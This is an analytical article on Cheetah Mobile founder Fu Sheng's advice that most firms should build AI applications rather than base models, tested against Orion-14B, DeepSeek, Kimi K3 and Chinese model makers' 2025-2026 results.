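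So the premise that base models are expensive depends on their size. By 2024 a company with a few good engineers could afford to train a mid-sized one. Competing with the leading models cost much more, and those models have since grown. Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026). That is almost 200 times as many as Orion-14B has.

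Orion's size also made it cheap to run privately. At 16 bits per parameter, the model needs 29 GB of memory, more than an ordinary graphics card has. OrionStar offered a version with 4-bit parameters, which was 70% smaller and, by its own measurements, performed about 1% worse. OrionStar's *Born for Enterprise Applications* says this version runs at 31 tokens a second on an Nvidia RTX 3060, a consumer card that usually has 12 GB of memory.

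The conversation takes up memory too. Based on the dimensions in the technical report, and without further compression, the model stores about 0.8 MB for every token it has read. A conversation of 4,096 tokens therefore adds 3.4 GB and only just fits on the card. OrionStar also advertised a version that could read 200,000 tokens at once, but this would need about 160 GB for the text alone, which is more than the cheap card can hold.

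### Whether Orion-14B contradicts the advice

OrionStar built its own base model, Orion-14B, although Fu thought most companies should not build one. On the June 2024 call, he said Cheetah kept to models of around 10 billion parameters because businesses could run them on their own machines at low cost and because this avoided large upfront spending on chips. He also said robots without a capable model would lose their competitiveness in the long run.

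These are good reasons to use a mid-sized model, but they do not show that OrionStar had to train one. Qwen-14B was about the same size, nearly as good in Chinese and English, and already free to download. Better performance in Japanese and Korean is the most convincing advantage in the report, but further training of an existing model might have achieved that for less. The project gave OrionStar's engineers experience, its sales staff something to show, and the company a model whose licence and training data it controlled.

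Orion-14B is consistent with the advice if the advice was only to stay out of the race for the largest models, but not if it was to leave base models to a few specialists. Any other company could have defended its own model on the same grounds, as a modest expense that built up skills and suited its customers, and a hundred-model war results when enough companies reason this way.

Fu's company then moved towards the stricter version. By June 2024, it was offering customers nearly all the leading open-source models alongside its own. Fu said there was no need for repeated large-scale model building, because the supply of language models already met demand. In January OrionStar had announced a larger model to rival those with a trillion parameters, but on the call Fu said Cheetah's models would not get much larger.

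### Fu's statements of 2024

On the call, Cheetah's first since November 2021, Fu announced that the company was moving its focus from consumers to businesses (MarketBeat transcript, 2024). AI and other business services made up 43% of revenue, and he expected that share to reach about half by the end of the year. An investor asked why a company would pay for private deployment when cloud providers were cutting prices and giving some models away. Fu answered that the models were useful mainly with internal documents, and that companies above a certain size did not want those documents to leave their control.

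A month later, at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, he called paid closed models a "stupid tax", a Chinese expression for money people lose through gullibility. He meant companies that spent millions a year on licences and access fees for a showpiece their employees could not use. In the same remarks to TMTPost, he said he was not entirely in the open-source camp. He said closed models might be slightly better because of the money and people behind them, and that open ones had not overtaken GPT-4 in overall ability, but he claimed open models were good enough for many specific jobs.

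Whether a closed model is worth paying for depends on how much money its extra accuracy saves. Suppose a company handles 10,000 questions a month, an open model answers 85% of them correctly and a closed one 90%, and each failure costs 10 yuan in staff time. The closed model saves 5,000 yuan a month, so it would be worth a charge of 2,000 yuan a month, but a licence costing millions would not be worth buying. Open models also cost money to run. In Yicai Global's 2023 report, a developer estimated that serving a hundred customers at once with Llama 2 would take more than a hundred servers. "Stupid tax" is fair for the showpiece, but too strong for closed models in general.

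By November 2024 Fu was putting more weight on data. At a press event with Cheetah's cloud business on the 27th, he named high-quality data and the demand for agent frameworks, the software for building agents, as the best opportunities. He had said in June that models were trained on internet data and could not know, for example, what Cheetah's own administrative staff needed. Such data is scarce, so it could supply what his argument for applications lacks. But it belongs to the customer, who can take it to another contractor.

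At the November event Fu also predicted that AI applications would take off in 2025 even if models stopped improving, according to Sina Technology's *Cheetah mobile's Fu Sheng*. He reasoned that existing models were good enough to support many applications and could solve a large share of problems. In July he had described the apparent slowdown in model progress as good for his business. That makes sense, because a halt would leave application makers with plenty of unused model capabilities to build on and would remove the danger that Zhu had pointed out, but his argument is harder to defend if models keep improving.

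## How the claims have fared, 2025 to 2026

Fu predicted that applications would take off even without better models. Models kept improving after November 2024, so this prediction has not been tested. Two of his other claims are easier to check. In July 2023 he said that free models were eroding the value of companies' spending on their own models, and his argument for applications implied that most of the money would go to whoever adapted a model to a particular job.

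### Which builders survived

A builder counts here as still training models if, since autumn 2025, it has released a new general model of its own or kept funding the development of one. It counts as having turned to applications if it now builds products or specialised models mainly on other companies' base models, and as gone if it has closed or sold itself.

The largest builders were still competing hard in the summer of 2026. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July, and three days later Alibaba previewed Qwen 3.8, which was almost as large at 2.4 trillion parameters (Tunguz, 2026). In August, Alibaba followed it with a much smaller version that cost a ninth as much to train as its predecessor (DoNews, *AI模型*, 2026). The Standard's *China's Zhipu AI revenue quintuples in first half, loss narrows* described Alibaba, ByteDance and Moonshot as cutting prices and racing to launch models. Zhipu,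 a spin-off from Tsinghua University, reported six versions of its GLM model in about 11 months (*Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026*, 2026). MiniMax spent $296.9 million on research and development in the same half-year, much of it on its next models (*MiniMax H1 2026 earnings analysis*, 2026).

| Builder | Position | Latest evidence | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Still training | Qwen3.8-Flash, August 2026 | DoNews |
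| ByteDance | Still training | New models, August 2026 | The Standard |
| Baidu | Still training | Ernie 5.0, November 2025 | Baidu's launch |
| Tencent | Still training | Hunyuan 2.0, December 2025 | Tencent's launch |
| Zhipu | Still training | GLM-5.3, August 2026 | Zhipu's interim results |
| Moonshot | Still training | Kimi K3, July 2026 | Tunguz |
| MiniMax | Still training | Research spending, first half of 2026 | *MiniMax H1 2026 earnings analysis* |
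| StepFun | Still training | Step 3.5 Flash, February 2026 | StepFun's release |
| Baichuan | Turned to applications | Medical model built on Alibaba's Qwen, August 2025 | Baichuan's release |
| 01.AI | Turned to applications | End of its largest training runs, January 2025 | Kai-Fu Lee's announcement |

Eight of the ten companies were still training models at the last date shown, and none had disappeared. Far more survived than the comparison with group-buying websites suggested, but these ten were famous partly because they had money. Most of the 238 models counted in October 2023 came from developers with less money, and companies that give up after one release rarely announce it.

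### DeepSeek

DeepSeek is not in the table because hardly anyone counted it among the contenders in 2023. Liang Wenfeng, who runs the hedge fund High-Flyer, founded it that July, in the middle of the hundred-model war. DeepSeek released V3, an open-weight base model, in December 2024, and on 20 January 2025 it released R1, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. A week later the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day, as investors wondered whether AI would need so many of its chips.

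Much of the alarm was about cost. DeepSeek put the rent for V3's final training run at $5.6 million, or 2.79 million chip-hours at $2 each. The formula used above for Orion-14B suggests that the figure is plausible. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for any one token. It trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴, operations. That is 15 times as many as for Orion-14B, and DeepSeek used 16 to 20 times as many chip-hours on the same type of chip. The $5.6 million leaves out staff, earlier experiments and the price of the chips.

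R1 fits what Fu said about Llama 2 in 2023. A free model had come close to the best paid ones, and owners of closed models had to respond. Baidu, which had long defended keeping its models closed, made its chatbot free in April 2025 and published the parameters of Ernie 4.5 in June.

DeepSeek fits his advice less well. It was a newcomer with no established product, exactly the kind of company Fu thought should build applications instead. Had it done so, application makers would have lost one of their best sources of free models. Fu had only said "most" companies, and one great success among a couple of hundred models is roughly what he would have expected. But few people in 2023 would have picked DeepSeek as the exception, and his advice is hard to apply without knowing in advance which few companies should build models.

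DeepSeek also joined the spending race, despite its cheap training. In August 2026 it was reportedly seeking to raise 50 billion yuan at a valuation of 500 billion yuan.

### Kimi K3 and Kai-Fu Lee's forecast

Two months after R1, Kai-Fu Lee told Bloomberg that just three Chinese models would survive the shakeout DeepSeek had set off. He expected DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance to dominate the market, and thought the United States might have four leaders. Lee knew the business from inside, but his company, 01.AI, had just given up its largest training runs, so he had a reason to think smaller companies could not win.

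Kimi K3 is the best evidence against him. According to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, K3 scored 57 on the Intelligence Index, which the testing company Artificial Analysis compiles from nine sets of economically useful tasks. Only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, with 60, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with 59, scored higher. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reported that, on the 35 tests Moonshot itself published, K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. Moonshot, a start-up that Lee had left out, therefore built a model close to the world's best.

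Chinese labs other than Moonshot also improved. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb measured how much earlier a closed model had reached the same score on the index as each leading open-weight model. DeepSeek's V3 was 9.8 months behind. By June 2026, DeepSeek's V4 Pro had narrowed the gap to 2.2 months, and Zhipu's GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind.

Moonshot improved K3 later in the year. The programmer Simon Willison reported that K3.1 Pro scored 55 on the index, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 53 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. These scores are lower than July's, probably because Artificial Analysis had made the index harder. In Moonshot's own tests, K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Willison wrote that no open-weight model had scored so highly against the best closed ones before, though Moonshot had not yet published the parameters and was about to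 do so.

How long Chinese companies can keep up depends partly on how they do it. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of using 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude and train their own models on them, according to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next*. Training on another model's outputs, called distillation, makes a follower partly dependent on the leader. But Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, told Axios that K3 was too good for distillation to explain, even though OpenAI has strong reason to make the same accusation as Anthropic.

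By December 2026 all three of Lee's favourites were still competing, but so were as many as six companies he had left out. He gave no date, so his forecast could still come true if investors lose patience. A company can build an excellent model and still run out of money. Zhipu raised HK$4.35 billion when it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, according to Mo and Chen (2026). That is about 3.9 billion yuan, less than the 4.72 billion it lost in 2025. Zhipu and MiniMax, which listed the same month, have since begun preparing to sell shares in mainland China as well.

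Free models have also become less useful for the kind of private deployment that Fu recommended in 2024. Even compressed to 4 bits per parameter, K3's weights alone take up about 1.4 terabytes of memory. They would fill 18 of the 80 GB chips on which OrionStar trained Orion-14B, whereas Orion-14B could run on a single consumer card. Most companies will have to rent a model of K3's size. Moonshot charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for K3.1 Pro, which Willison found to be half the price of Claude Opus 5.5 but the same as that of GPT-6.1 Sol.

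### Where the money went

Revenue and costs have both grown fastest at the model makers. MiniMax's revenue nearly quadrupled in the first half of 2026, but it lost $358.0 million, according to Quartr's *MiniMax Group (100) H1 2026 earnings summary* (2026). On the application side, Mininglamp Technology, which makes business software, reports its figures in *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended 30 June 2026* (2026). Kingsoft, which owns the WPS office programs and an online games business, is much larger. TMTPost's *金山软件第三季度营收24.39亿元同比增长1%，经调整净利润增长12%* (2026) covers its latest quarter. Cheetah Mobile's figures come from the annual results it published in March 2026.

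| Company | Main business | Period | Revenue (RMB million) | Change in a year | Net loss per yuan of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | Models | First half of 2026 | 954 | +400% | 2.17 |
| MiniMax | Models | First half of 2026 | about 780 | +283% | 3.07 |
| Mininglamp | Business software | First half of 2026 | 760 | +18% | 0.08 |
| Kingsoft | Office software, games | Third quarter of 2026 | 2,439 | +1% | 0.08 |
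| Cheetah Mobile | Utilities, advertising, cloud, robots | 2025 | 1,150 | +43% | 0.22 |

Zhipu, a model maker, is growing fast but is still far from a profit. Its gross margin was 26%, meaning it kept 26 yuan of every 100 in revenue after the direct cost of serving customers. It spent RMB2.13 billion on research and development in the half-year. To cover that alone at the same margin, it would need revenue of about RMB8.1 billion every six months, more than eight times what it had. J.P. Morgan analysts expected revenue of RMB5 billion for 2026 and an adjusted profit by 2028, according to *China's Zhipu AI revenue quintuples in first half, loss narrows* (Mo and Baptista, 2026). To reach that 2026 figure, Zhipu would need more than four times as much revenue in the second half as in the first.

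Zhipu's growth still counts against the argument that customers will not pay much for a model. In 2025 it earned 73.7% of its revenue by installing models on customers' own machines, the business that Fu had called critical in 2024. In the first half of 2026 that share fell to 13.5%, while sales of access over the internet, mostly for writing software, rose more than 27-fold to RMB825 million. Part of the change came from Zhipu's decision to cut back on selling licences, but customers clearly wanted the service. By April Zhipu had raised its price per token by 83% since the start of the year, according to China Daily (2026). In August it launched a model at a tenth of the price of GLM-5.2, so the price pressure Fu expected does exist, at least below the top of the range.

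Zhipu also sells programming assistants by subscription, and it wants to charge for completed tasks. Zhu had warned that models would absorb the products built on them, and Zhipu, a model company, is deliberately moving into applications. Fu was right that customers pay for finished work, but he gave less weight to the chance that the model's owner would do that work itself.

Application companies have lost much less, but they haven't grown nearly as fast. Mininglamp's adjusted result went from a profit of RMB25 million to a loss of RMB59 million. Kingsoft did better, with operating profit up 40% to RMB388 million, although it made a net loss. Its revenue from individual WPS users rose 17% while the number of active devices rose only 1.3%, according to Yicai's *金山软件发布2026三季度财报* (2026). It therefore earned more from nearly the same number of users, possibly because of AI features, though it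 doesn't report revenue from those separately. Kingsoft already had its customers before ChatGPT, which fits what Zhu said about established companies.

Some of the clearest profits were in chips. Cambricon, which designs AI processors in China, made a profit of RMB2.31 billion on revenue of RMB6.00 billion in the first half of 2026, according to DoNews. That profit was larger than Zhipu's loss. Dubach (2026) suggested in *I Tried Kimi K3 Inside Claude Code* that open-weight models could push value up into applications and down into chips, power and the systems that run models. So far, the evidence for a shift to applications is the weaker of the two.

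### What Cheetah's accounts can and cannot show

Robots brought in a small share of Cheetah's revenue in 2025, although the company's overall results look like a success for Fu's strategy. Total revenue rose 42.6%, and the "AI and others" segment brought in RMB535 million, or 46.5% of the total. Robots made up 27% of that segment, about RMB145 million, according to MarketBeat's *Cheetah Mobile Q4 2025 Earnings Report* (2026), a transcript of the company's call on 24 March. Most of the rest came from placing advertisements abroad for Chinese companies and helping businesses manage cloud services. Fu had expected AI and business services to make up about half of revenue by the end of 2024. Their share was 32.5% in the last quarter of that year and 49.5% a year later.

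Excluding share-based pay and write-downs on acquired businesses, the company made an operating profit of RMB14 million, its first annual one in six years. Including those costs, it made an operating loss of RMB179 million, and shareholders' net loss was RMB258 million. The older internet business earned an adjusted RMB115 million, while the "AI and others" segment lost RMB274 million. Even if all the write-downs were in the AI segment, excluding them would still leave it with a loss of about RMB100 million.

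In the third quarter of 2026, Cheetah's revenue fell 16.1% from a year earlier and it made an operating loss of RMB40 million, ChinaTechNews reported. It showed a net profit of RMB63 million only because it had sold a stake in a gaming-related company. But robot revenue rose 48.3% to RMB62 million, helped by a maker of robotic arms that Cheetah had bought in July 2025, and the robot segment's adjusted loss almost halved to RMB24 million.

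Most of the fall came from advertising agency work, where revenue dropped 64.5% after a large global advertising platform changed its rebates. Cheetah had lost its overseas business in 2020 because of Google's decisions, and six years later another platform's decision cost it tens of millions of yuan in one quarter. Companies that build on someone else's model face a similar risk, although switching models is easier than replacing the world's main advertising platforms.

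None of this settles whether applications were the better bet, because a drop in advertising rebates and a profit on a gaming stake are not evidence about language models. A fair test would compare the return on all the money investors put into Chinese model companies after 2023, including those that failed, with the return on all the money put into applications. It would also need an estimate of how Cheetah would have done if it had spent the same sums on a large model. Judging by Zhipu's losses, Cheetah could not have kept up that spending for long. It had RMB1.5 billion in cash at the end of 2025, less than a third of what Zhipu lost that year.

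### How Fu's view moved

In October 2025 Fu and Zhu returned to their argument in a discussion about agents. In an interview on 16 January 2026, published as DataYuan's *AI Hits the "1% Wall", Fu Sheng on How Agents Can Cross* (2026), Fu said base models still had significant room to improve and that their abilities limited what an agent could do. In 2024 he had welcomed signs of a slowdown and called existing models good enough for many applications, but by 2026 his products depended on better ones.

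The interview describes accuracy below 98% as unacceptable in serious business use, and Fu wanted 99.9% for robots. High accuracy matters because errors accumulate. If an agent gets each step right 98% of the time, and one mistake ruins the task, it completes a 20-step task only 67% of the time (0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67). At 99.9% per step, it succeeds 98% of the time. Fu's remedy was to narrow the job. At 98% per step, the agent completes a five-step task 90% of the time. This is sensible advice for a company that cannot improve the model, but a better model reduces the need for it and may let a general agent take over the narrow job.

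He also said that only China and the United States could train large base models, and that the United States was ahead for now. By March, two years after Orion-14B, Cheetah was following the stricter version of his advice. In his prepared remarks on that month's call, he explained how the company could compete without training its own base model. He said the advantage lay in the systems built around a model, which coordinate tasks, use tools and control costs.

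An analyst from JPMorgan asked where the lasting value would end up. Fu replied that there would be room for cloud companies, model makers and applications for perhaps three to five years. He expected models to keep competing for a long time because different models suited different tasks. His answers come from a rough live translation, so the wording is approximate. This was a more modest claim than his earlier case for applications, and he gave up part of the reasoning behind that case, since in 2023 he had stressed how similar the free and paid models were becoming. If models differ in what they do well, their makers have something to charge for, but an application that picks the right model for each task is also worth more.

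Cheetah's main new product, EasyClaw, shows how the sharing works. It lets people build agents on OpenClaw, an open-source framework, and charges them for the tokens they use. Fu said Cheetah was not yet seeking a profit on those tokens, so for now most of what users pay goes to the companies supplying the models. He hoped people would stay once an agent had learned their habits, but conceded its special features were not yet a barrier to competitors.

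He was even franker in a late May 2026 interview, which Huxiu published in July. Asked about the ten years since he declared the company "all in" on AI, he admitted he had not made another hit like those of the PC and mobile eras. He still believed a small company could win by focusing on one thing. But his examples included a model builder, OpenAI, which had risen against Google, and he also admired how quickly another model builder, Anthropic, had grown with a tenth of DeepMind's staff.

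Fu himself chose a 15 kg electric wheelchair with a carbon-fibre body and OrionStar's navigation technology. On the March call he had said that robots sell slowly because customers must first work out what a robot is for and then change how they work, whereas people already know why they need a wheelchair. The wheelchair had not brought in any revenue at that point.
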